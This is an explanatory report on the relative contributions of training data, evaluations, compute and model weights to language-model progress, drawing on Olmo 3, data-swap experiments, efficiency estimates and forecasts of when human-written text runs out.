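# Relative contributions of data, evaluations and model weights to frontier AI progress

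## What are data, evaluations and weights, and what is being compared?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It gets its abilities from training rather than from hand-written rules. Developers feed a very large amount of text to a network of simple connected units, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the strength of each connection to reduce the network's prediction errors. These strengths are numbers called weights. Once training ends, anyone with the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model.

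Frontier AI companies, meaning those with the most capable models, spend heavily on data, on computing power (compute) and on methods for turning the two into good weights. They also run many evaluations, which are procedures for scoring what a model can do. Researchers disagree about which of these explains recent progress. The answer matters in practice because much of the debate about AI security concerns the theft of finished weights. If progress comes mainly from better data and evaluations, a company that guards only its weights may leave more important assets unprotected.

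### From raw text to a file of weights

Frontier developers publish little about how they train their models, so the clearest view of the process comes from smaller models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the weights. The models have 7 billion or 32 billion weights. They are not frontier models, but their training stages are broadly those that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes for general-purpose AI.

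The pool started as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules removed spam, non-English pages and pages that were too short or too repetitive, which left 38.8 billion. About two thirds of those were exact copies of others. Removing the exact copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion documents. Adding scientific papers, computer code and mathematical pages brought the pool to about 9 trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and is, on average, somewhat shorter than a word.

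The team drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from this pool, using evaluations to decide what to include. It trained many tiny models of 30 million weights, each on a different blend of sources, and scored them all on a set of test questions. It then used a regression to predict the score of any blend, and chose the highest-scoring blend that did not repeat any source too often. This blend leaned heavily towards science, mathematics and software. When the team instead used tests that emphasised question answering, mathematics or coding, the same procedure produced a different blend each time, so Olmo 3's training data depended on which tests its developers chose.

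Such tests are hard to build. A tiny model answers many questions no better than chance, so right-or-wrong scoring cannot distinguish a good blend from a bad one. Instead, the team measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer, which improves smoothly long before the model starts answering correctly. It also dropped some benchmarks (fixed, shared evaluations for comparing models) because their scores fluctuated too much to guide a decision.

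The larger network then went through pre-training, the first and broadest stage, in which it learned to predict 5.5 trillion tokens of this text. This took about 45 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips. Researchers measure the compute of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, uses the standard approximation of six times the number of training tokens times the number of weights. For the larger Olmo 3, that gives 6 × 5.5 trillion × 32 billion, or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

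The team then ran a short middle stage of training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen particular skills. To test a candidate dataset with little compute, it continued training on 5 billion tokens from the dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text, and compared the result with a run on web text alone. For mathematics, it considered 25 sources in 80 trial runs and kept five sources. The smaller model's score on the team's mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during this stage, which added less than 2% to its training tokens.

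That is a striking gain from a small amount of data, though some of it comes from aiming at the test. One of the five sources consists of machine-written problems modelled on the practice questions of MATH, a benchmark that counts towards the score. The team also kept a few benchmarks out of development. The finished 7-billion-parameter base model beat its predecessor by 13 points on the mathematics tests used during development and by just under 8 on the mathematics benchmark the team had held back. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap between the two gains is only suggestive.

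Post-training turned the result into a model that reasons at length and follows instructions. The 32-billion-parameter model first learned to imitate about 2.25 million worked examples. Other companies' models had written many of the answers, so this step was partly distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Next it learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, during reinforcement learning, it attempted problems and was rewarded when its answer passed a check, which can be fully automatic for mathematics or code. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 66.2% after imitation, 70.7% after the paired answers and 72.5% after reinforcement learning. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score to 78.1%.

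Data and evaluation are hard to tell apart when a mathematics problem comes with an automatic checker, because the problem is both training data and a small test. If the checker accepts wrong answers, the model learns to give them. This is a good reason to treat data and evaluations together, as the claim examined here does, even though they look like separate budget items.

Evaluations also settled the smaller choices, such as which of several training settings to keep and which version to release. While Ettinger and colleagues were developing the recipe for the smaller reasoning model, evaluation took between 10% and 20% of their compute budget.

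Training Olmo 3 produced a list of 32 billion numbers, the model's weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 64 gigabytes, while the filtered web text alone took up 36,500. The weights contain the facts and skills the model learned in training, in a form that a machine can run but people can barely read. They do not contain the filtering rules, the rejected data blends, the 80 trial runs or the tests. Someone with only the weights could use Olmo 3 and train it further, but would not have a record of how to make its successor.

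### Moving the frontier and holding a capability

The claim that data and evaluations matter more than securing weights conflates two questions. The first is what advances the frontier, so that next year's best model can do things no model can do today. The second is who has the capabilities that already exist. Someone who steals a company's weights gains its model's capabilities that same day, but the theft does not improve the world's best model.

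Distillation shows the same split. Bengio and colleagues point out that it needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, though it can spread advanced capabilities quickly. Data and evaluations matter primarily for advancing the frontier, while weight security matters primarily for keeping control of existing capabilities.

This separation holds only for first effects. A rival with excellent data can rebuild a capability without theft, and a thief can use a stolen model to write training data for a new one. Security also slows research. Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that when fewer employees have access to the weights, fewer can contribute to the project, and that restricting who can see ideas leaves fewer people looking at each problem.

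In its strongest form, the claim is that the lasting advantage lies in the ability to produce weights, and that any particular set of them is replaceable. Stolen weights would give a thief one generation of capability, which loses its edge when the next generation arrives, while an organisation that knows how to build better datasets and tests can make the next model and the one after it. The researcher Beren Millidge supplies the main premise in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). In his experience, few purely algorithmic improvements have had a massive effect. The largest he names are the switch to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and the discovery of how to do the middle stage of training, and he stresses that both depend vitally on their datasets.

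The argument also depends on stolen weights losing their value quickly. This premise is the less secure of the two, because how quickly they lose value depends on what the thief wants them for. A model that falls behind the frontier becomes less valuable to a company that competes for customers, but it can still do everything it could do before. If a stolen model can help an attacker break into computer networks, it can still do so after its owner has released a better one, at least until defenders have caught up.

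One objection is that weights already embody every other input. RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes them as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and compute. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights avoids nearly all of that cost. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, replies that the weights alone give little insight into research and development, because they don't include the algorithmic secrets. The two positions are compatible, since the objection is strong on what a thief can do with the stolen model, while Banerjee is addressing whether the thief can build a better one.

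The other objection is that compute outweighs everything else. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, attributed 60% to 95% of the gains to increased compute and training data, and 5% to 40% to new algorithms. But the larger share combines data and compute because, as the formula above shows, training a network of a given size on more tokens takes more compute. Higher-quality data produces better results from the same compute, and unless someone measures its effect separately, that effect tends to be counted under "algorithms". One study can therefore attribute most of the gains to compute and data, and another to better data, and the two may disagree much less than their headlines suggest.

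### The compute multiplier

Comparing these inputs requires a common unit, usually the compute multiplier, which is the factor by which a better method or dataset reduces the compute needed to reach the same performance. For example, if a model trained on an old dataset needs 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a certain score, and a model of the same design trained on a new dataset needs 10¹⁸ FLOP, the new dataset has a multiplier of 3.

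Improving the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, might give a further multiplier of 2. If the two improvements do not interfere with each other, their multipliers combine to 6, and reaching the old score takes 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The saving credited to each improvement depends on which is added first. If the dataset comes first, it saves 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the optimiser saves only 0.5 × 10¹⁸. If the optimiser comes first, it saves 1.5 × 10¹⁸ and the dataset saves 10¹⁸. Splitting the credit in proportion to the multipliers does not work either, because a useless change has a multiplier of 1 and would get a quarter of the credit alongside the dataset's 3.

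Logarithms solve both problems because they turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithms of 3 and 2 are 0.48 and 0.30, which add up to 0.78, the logarithm of 6. The dataset therefore gets 0.48 out of 0.78, or about 61%, whichever order the improvements arrive in, and a useless change gets zero. Extra compute can be measured on the same scale. Anson Ho explains in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI that researchers multiply the compute a developer uses by the efficiency gain and call the product effective compute. If the developer in the example also uses ten times as much compute, effective compute rises sixtyfold, and the shares become 56% for the extra compute, 27% for the dataset and 17% for the optimiser.

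The choice of scale also matters for real measurements. *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, finds multipliers of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model design, and reports that the data gain is 3.24 times as large. On a logarithmic scale, the data gain is about 1.9 times as large.

Evaluations have no multiplier of their own, because their contribution is counted in that of the datasets and methods they helped to select. Weight security has none either, because protecting a model's weights does not reduce the compute needed to train the next model. Calculating any multiplier requires an evaluation to define "the same performance", so the result depends on the test. A dataset full of mathematics will have a large multiplier on a mathematics test and perhaps a negligible one on a test of general knowledge. If the old data contained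 nothing about a subject, a model trained on it may not reach the new score with any amount of compute, in which case the multiplier has no finite value.

A multiplier can also change as models grow. Ho cites experiments in which replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a multiplier of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates how far this could go with an algorithm worth a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 at 10²⁵. Small experiments may therefore give badly wrong estimates of what an improvement is worth at the frontier. The runs behind the figures of 12.0 and 3.7 used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about one hundred-thousandth of what the larger Olmo 3 took.

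## How much of past progress came from better data?

The most direct way to separate the effect of data from that of model design is to train old designs on new data and new designs on old data, and see which swap helps more. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published such an experiment in September 2026, which produced the multipliers of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for model design. Other researchers have worked from less direct evidence. One group traces most efficiency gains to two changes in how developers design and size their models, and another attributes 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. These results conflict less than they seem to, because each team counts improvements in data under a different heading.

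### Old models on new data

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public collection of training text. A recipe covers everything about a training run except the text and compute, including the network's design, the optimiser and the rate at which the weights change. The recipes range from that of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to that of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, filtered scrapes of the whole web with a classifier, a small model that predicts which pages will improve a larger model's performance.

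Patel and Han trained each of the seven recipes on each of the seven collections with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To see how scores rise with compute, they also trained at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, repeating those runs at least three times from different random starting points. At every budget they looked for the model size that made the best use of the compute.

Researchers usually judge pre-training by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text, because some text is easier to predict. Patel and Han therefore used OLMES, a suite of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

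On a logarithmic scale, the multipliers of 12.0 and 3.7 give data 66% of the combined gain.

That split assumes that the two gains multiply, in which case moving from the 2019 recipe and text to the 2025 recipe and text would save a factor of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. The improvements therefore overlap, and the order in which one adds them again affects data's share. If both single figures start from the 2019 baseline, adding the new data first accounts for a factor of 12 and leaves 1.25 for the recipe, which gives data 92% of the logarithmic gain. Adding the new recipe first leaves a factor of about 4 for data, or 52%. The average of the two orders is 72%. Data accounts for at least half either way, but the precise figure of 66% deserves little weight.

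Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because a simple sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the text explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But the gap between 44 and 15 is in compute, not scores. Where scores rise slowly with compute, a small shortfall in the score corresponds to a large shortfall in the compute multiplier.

The 12.0 also comes much more from better text than from more text. By the common rule of about 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model of roughly 290 million weights on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens are enough for that, but a frontier developer would use them up almost immediately. At that scale, the larger size of the newer collections is an additional advantage that this experiment could not measure.

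How well a dataset scores depends heavily on the test. The Pile is newer and far more varied than OpenWebText, but it did much worse on OLMES. Its 22 sources include medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, while OLMES consists mostly of questions in ordinary English prose. Patel and Han think little of what a model learns from patents carries over. The ranking might well have been reversed on a coding benchmark.

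The paper also gives two reasons why the experiment probably overstates data's share of progress at the frontier. First, low-quality text harms small models more than large ones, because small models have less capacity. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because so little text survives that the developer has to repeat it many times. Second, much of the work on model design has gone into making huge runs possible, by keeping training stable across many thousands of chips or by fitting longer documents into memory. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP on passages of 2,048 tokens gets almost no benefit from that work.

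There is a little evidence from larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of web datasets in which the creators of a new dataset claim a tenfold efficiency gain for it. Most of the older datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. The claimed gain is close to 12.0, which suggests that careful selection still improves efficiency in runs larger than Patel and Han's. But even 10²² FLOP is only about a hundredth of the larger Olmo 3's training compute.

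Another rough check comes from nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes guesses at the sources of this 600-fold saving: a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering optimisations and 8 from better data. By his estimates, data accounts for about 45% of the non-hardware saving on a logarithmic scale. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he did not test the split. However, his factor of 8 for data is fairly close to the 12.0 that Patel and Han later measured for a similar change of training text.

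### Where the other studies put data

Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which implies a total reduction of around 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues later investigated which inventions produced that reduction.

They first took a small transformer of 3.6 million weights and removed its modern components one at a time, measuring how much extra compute the model then needed. Removing most components raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Going all the way from an LSTM, the older network design that the transformer replaced, to a modern transformer cut it by a factor of only 7.9 at this scale. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the kind of overlap that Patel and Han found is also common among changes to model design.

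They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to see how far the transformer's advantage grows with compute. The advantage was a factor of 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a notable model's training budget in 2023, gives a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, named after a model that DeepMind described in 2022, contributes another factor of 3.7. Developers had been training networks that were too large for the amount of text used, and the correction was to train smaller networks on more text. All the other improvements contribute a factor of about 2.6. The combined factor is roughly 3,360, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

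Some of what looks like a steady flow of new algorithms is really growth in compute. A developer who adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would seem to get more efficient every year, because the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models gains 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with ordinary transformers.

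Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text and scored it by its loss on that text, so data could not have contributed to any of the factors they measured. Any contribution from data must fall in the gap between 3,360 and 22,000, a factor of 6.5, or about 19% of the total on a logarithmic scale. They list data selection as one possible explanation for the gap, alongside better tokenization and many small inventions. The size of the gap is uncertain. If the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers were 25% smaller or larger, the 3,360 figure could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, and at the upper end there would be no gap.

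Fogelson, one of the co-authors, has since written that they do not claim that data must fill the gap, and certainly not that it explains broader improvements in capabilities. The distinction matters because Epoch AI's figure of 22,000 also rests on how well models predict text, in this case from two standard collections, one of them from Wikipedia. Training on thousands of worked mathematics problems might greatly improve a model's mathematics but barely change how well it predicts an encyclopaedia article, so a study that scores models on text prediction will miss much of the effect of better data.

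The two experiments are therefore compatible. The largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from the switch to transformers, which happened before Patel and Han's period begins with GPT-2. Patel and Han's results also exclude the gain from the Chinchilla correction, because they looked for the best model size for every recipe, including the old ones. Without these two changes, Gundlach and colleagues find small gains from model design, much as Patel and Han do. The Chinchilla correction is also hard to classify as either data or algorithms, because it counts as an algorithm but consists of using more data for each weight.

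We can learn little about the frontier from either experiment. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses finished models instead of training new ones. It uses the scores of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. It converts each score to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and fits a regression with four parts: training compute, release period, developer and an unexplained remainder.

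In this regression, ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Models from the last period score 0.69 higher than models from the first with the same compute and developer. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives about 0.88, so the gain over time is equivalent to using 10^0.88, or about 7.5, times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues call this gain shared progress. By the same conversion, the most efficient developer uses compute about 61 times as efficiently as the small developers that serve as the baseline. Within one company, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

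At the frontier, growth in compute matters far more than all of this. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute. GPT-4.5's log-odds were 2.5 higher. More compute accounts for a rise of 2.9, shared progress for 0.7 and the change of developer for 0.3, leaving a remainder of −1.3.

That negative remainder is a reason for caution. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. If this one is too high, the regression overstates the effect of scale, and a large negative term is needed to match the actual score. GPT-4.5 may also have used its compute inefficiently. When Mertens and colleagues leave out every model with an estimate of this kind, the best late model is DeepSeek V3, and compute rises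 about 80-fold instead of 5,000-fold. More compute then adds 1.5 to the log-odds, and shared progress adds 0.7. The parts of this second breakdown do not add up to the total given, so it is only a rough guide, but compute is still the largest contributor.

The regression has no term for data. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from the number of weights and training tokens, so a larger dataset counts as more compute. If a developer increases weights and tokens by the same factor, as Chinchilla scaling recommends, 5,000 times the compute means about 70 times as many weights and 70 times as many tokens. On a logarithmic scale, half of the growth in compute then comes from more training text.

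Better text can raise any of the other three parts. It raises shared progress when everyone adopts an improved public dataset, the developer's term when one company builds its own, and the remainder when it is used in only one model. Some of the large differences between developers probably come from data. Microsoft's multiplier of about 60 is among the highest, and its Phi models are a well-known example of training on carefully targeted synthetic text. On a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the spread within companies grows from 41 to 186, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because the same pattern would appear if those developers had better training methods.

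### Is the rest mostly data?

All this work largely leaves out the data that frontier companies buy or make for themselves. Beren Millidge argues that most so-called algorithmic progress is data progress, and this data is central to his argument. His main example compares Llama 2, from 2023, with Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025. Qwen3 is far better, though the two have practically the same design and training setup. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the skills that people test. He also argues that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would be substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Nobody released such a model, so the benefit of the new data tends to be credited to scale.

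The example is persuasive about model design, since a design that hardly changed cannot explain a large improvement. It is weaker evidence about data quality, because part of Qwen3's lead comes from the extra compute needed to train a model of the same size on a larger dataset, and the two models also differ in post-training. Millidge says he has no detailed evidence beyond his own experience. He proposed training an old and a new recipe on both an old and a new dataset with the same compute, and predicted that the datasets would matter more. Patel and Han's experiment is very nearly that test, and its result supports his prediction, at least at small scale and with filtered web pages in place of the specialised material he had in mind.

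His argument gives reason to doubt that a data multiplier measures general progress. By his account, Qwen3 was trained on enormous numbers of synthetic mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 might well be better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that. When a developer chooses data to improve results on a particular test, the multiplier on that test will be large, but some of the gain will not carry over to anything else.

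In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho calls Millidge's argument the best he knows for the importance of data, and finds the part about synthetic data and distillation the strongest. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute, a 30- to 40-fold reduction. Part of that reduction arises because researchers normally count only the compute that goes into the smaller model and leave out the teacher's. The smaller model also reproduces a capability that already exists. Ho thinks distillation probably matters less for frontier models, though he suspects that OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

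Ho is not fully convinced that better data explains all of the progress, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very rapid progress. He has similar doubts about the work of Gundlach and colleagues, who extrapolated results from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude of compute. He concludes that both explanations are important but that neither clearly accounts for all of it. In his view, data is favoured by the fact that models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. An advantage that only grows with compute cannot explain that improvement.

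DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the score of two families of open models from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark with roughly a tenth of their compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes written largely with an AI model, cites this as evidence of hidden algorithmic skill. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training collection held 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the collection behind the other two. He considers better data and better private methods both plausible explanations, and the published scores are not enough to decide between them.

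### How fast the rest has grown

Data's share of total progress also depends on how much progress came from other sources. Ho defines software progress as any reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether it comes from algorithms or data. The published estimates of its speed that he collected have central values between about 3× and 20× a year, with error bars from 1.1× to 300×.

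In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated the effect of compute alone from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share the same data and methods. Multiplying compute by 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms) raised the score by 0.168 on average. Frontier models gained 0.297 a year beyond what their extra compute explained. A year of software progress therefore raised the score as much as multiplying compute by 2.72 to the power 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 6.

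The 0.168 is the weakest part of the estimate. Ho and colleagues get 4 a year if they use Llama 2 alone and 20 if they use Llama 3.1 alone. They also had to assume the same rate for small and large models, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute. The 6 includes everything that changes between model generations, so it combines algorithms and data in unknown proportions.

Simpler methods can give badly wrong estimates. One measures how quickly training compute falls among models of similar capability. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million. Ho treats such cases as obvious outliers, but with only a handful of models on each trend line, less extreme cases can easily distort a result. He also accepts a criticism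 of Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which assumed that all companies had equally good algorithms and data at any given time. After correcting for this, the estimated rate of improvement could be as much as nine times slower.

| Estimate | Yearly software progress | Range | Where better data counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | Measured separately, for public web text only |
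| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | about 1.8 to 2.6 | Outside the measured gains |
| Epoch AI, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Mixed with algorithms, as far as it improves text prediction |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | not given | Spread over shared progress, developer and remainder; 3.5 is shared progress alone |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 | Mixed with algorithms |
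| Ho's own best guess, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | Mixed with algorithms |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because Patel and Han's reflects only random variation in their runs, while Ho's is a personal judgement about all possible sources of error.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about 4x a year. Byrnes finds it hard to believe that algorithms improved this fast, since 4x a year compounds to about 16,000x over seven years, and he suspects double counting. For example, when a company buys more chips, the extra communication between them might cut the useful share of their computing power from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the share to 60%, they have made a 1.5x gain, but anyone who counted the new chips at the usual 60% has already included it.

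Whether compute contributed most depends on how fast software improved. The compute behind notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. If software improved at Patel and Han's joint rate of 1.57 a year, compute accounts for about 76% of total progress on a logarithmic scale and software for 24%. If data accounts for between half and nine tenths of software progress, it accounts for about 12% to 22% of all progress. At Epoch AI's software rate of 3 a year, compute's share falls to 56%. At Ho's best guess of 10, it falls to 38%, and data could be the largest factor if it makes up more than about three fifths of software progress.

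The studies that measure compute directly support ranking it as the largest contributor to progress, though much of the added compute went into processing more text. They also support crediting data with a large part of the remaining progress, probably more than half in the pre-training of small models since 2019. Extending that share to frontier models, or to higher estimates of the rate of software progress, is guesswork.

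Post-training is the largest gap in this evidence. Patel and Han left it out, although they believe reinforcement learning has produced so many of the past two years' gains that pre-training alone is no longer the main question. Gundlach and colleagues stop in 2023, and Mertens and colleagues excluded models that reason at length. Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford argues in his slides *Back to the future* that simple algorithms with the right data can achieve a lot in post-training, but this is his judgement, not a measurement. The few available numbers are crude. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models were worth about a tenfold increase in training compute on science and mathematics benchmarks, and an informal, unexplained figure of 3 a year from Anthropic. Neither separates the contribution of the training tasks from that of the methods, and developers publish too little about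 their post-training compute for outsiders to work out a trend.

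## Is human-written text running out?

A shortage of text would close off one of the main sources of past progress. The web probably still holds several times as much usable public text as the largest disclosed training set. But if training sets keep growing at their past rate, they will match the supply in about 2028. Access is a separate problem, because some text on the web may be off limits to developers.

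### How much usable text there is

The best-known estimate of the supply of usable public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024, *Will we run out of data?*).

One estimate of the amount of text on the indexed web starts with the size of Google's index, estimated at 250 billion pages, though it could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. Common Crawl's archive suggests that an average page contains about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These central values give a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that draws each quantity from its full range gives a median of 510 trillion.

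This raw total needs two adjustments. First, much of the web is too poor in quality to be worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues estimate from earlier filtering experiments that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it after removing copies. Second, a model can learn from the same text more than once, although each pass teaches it less. They assume that repetition makes a collection worth three to five times its size. For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens leaves about 100 trillion different tokens, and tripling that to account for repetition gives the headline figure of about 300 trillion.

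In their second method, they use large platforms' user statistics to estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. The total for all years so far is about 3,100 trillion, but that includes pages that search engines cannot reach, so it serves only as an upper limit.

The quality adjustment is the hardest part to defend. Researchers have no accepted measure of quality, so Villalobos and colleagues call one dataset better than another if the same amount of it produces a better model. That comparison changes as filters improve. In 2022, the same team estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use all of it by 2024. Although the web hardly changed afterward, the estimate rose fivefold when other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can produce better models than books and scientific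 papers, and by another factor of two to five when they found that repeating data does little harm.

Olmo 3 gives a rough check on the adjustment. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens, so by their percentages 13 trillion to 52 trillion should be usable. The Olmo 3 team's pool held only about 9 trillion, partly because the team kept only English pages. Still, a developer with strict standards may find the supply closer to the low end of the range. If 10% is usable and repetition triples the supply, the whole indexed web would provide the equivalent of about 150 trillion tokens.

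Villalobos and colleagues also expected only modest gains from selecting text more carefully. Patel and Han's results suggest larger gains, at least for small models. But stricter selection leaves less text, so a developer could run short of the most useful text long before it runs short of less useful text.

### When training sets would catch up

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand for text by combining two equally weighted forecasts. One extends the past trend in dataset size, which grew by a factor of 2.4 a year across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The other starts from expected growth in compute. At the usual 20 tokens per model weight and six operations per weight per token, a training run of C operations needs √(20C/6) tokens. The text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs only ten times as much text.

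The combined forecast puts the median date for reaching the limit at 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock to grow to about 400 trillion tokens by 2028, enough for a balanced training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Those dates assume that developers keep to the balanced ratio of 20 tokens per weight. In practice, many overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more tokens per weight than that. The resulting model is somewhat worse than the same training compute could have produced, but it costs less to run. For a company with many customers, that saving can easily outweigh the loss in quality.

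Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using five times as many tokens per weight. With compute fixed, the developer shrinks the network by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and increases the text by the same factor. That increase in text equals nearly a year of growth at the past rate, so it brings the date forward from 2028 to 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 requires ten times as much text and brings the date forward to 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 by a factor of about 10.

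### What developers have disclosed since

The forecast started from typical large datasets of about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. Growth by a factor of 2.4 a year implies 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. The disclosed figures are fairly close to these. In April 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, and Meta gave about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, according to Tramel's *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker*. In 2026, DeepSeek reported more than 32 trillion for its V4 models, and the model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* gives more than 35 trillion. The largest figure is about 48 trillion, for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5*, released in April 2026.

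The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training datasets grow 2.5x a year. At that rate, Xiaomi's 48 trillion tokens would become 120 trillion in April 2027, 300 trillion in April 2028 and 750 trillion in April 2029. The central date is therefore still 2028, as in the original median forecast. Because growth compounds, the tenfold uncertainty about the stock moves the date by only about two and a half years. The growth rate matters more, and estimates of it vary widely.

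| Yearly growth from 48 trillion tokens in April 2026 | Reaches 100 trillion | Reaches 300 trillion | Reaches 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7x, Epoch AI's trend for language models | late 2026 | late 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 2.5x, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | early 2027 | spring 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 1.8x, from Llama 3 (15 trillion, April 2024) to MiMo-V2.5 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
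| 1.2x, from Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) to MiMo-V2.5 | 2030 | 2036 | 2042 |

The bottom row is based on only two models, so it is a poor forecast, but it does show how much the growth in disclosed training sets slowed after early 2025. Human-written text may have grown even more slowly. MiMo-V2.5 also handles images and video, and an unknown share of its 48 trillion tokens is not text. Some of the text in other training sets was generated by models. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* trained on 17 trillion tokens from a dataset for which more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens were generated, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a training mix with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

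Token counts are not strictly comparable either, because developers split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a training run of 12.5 trillion tokens, which would have been more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared.

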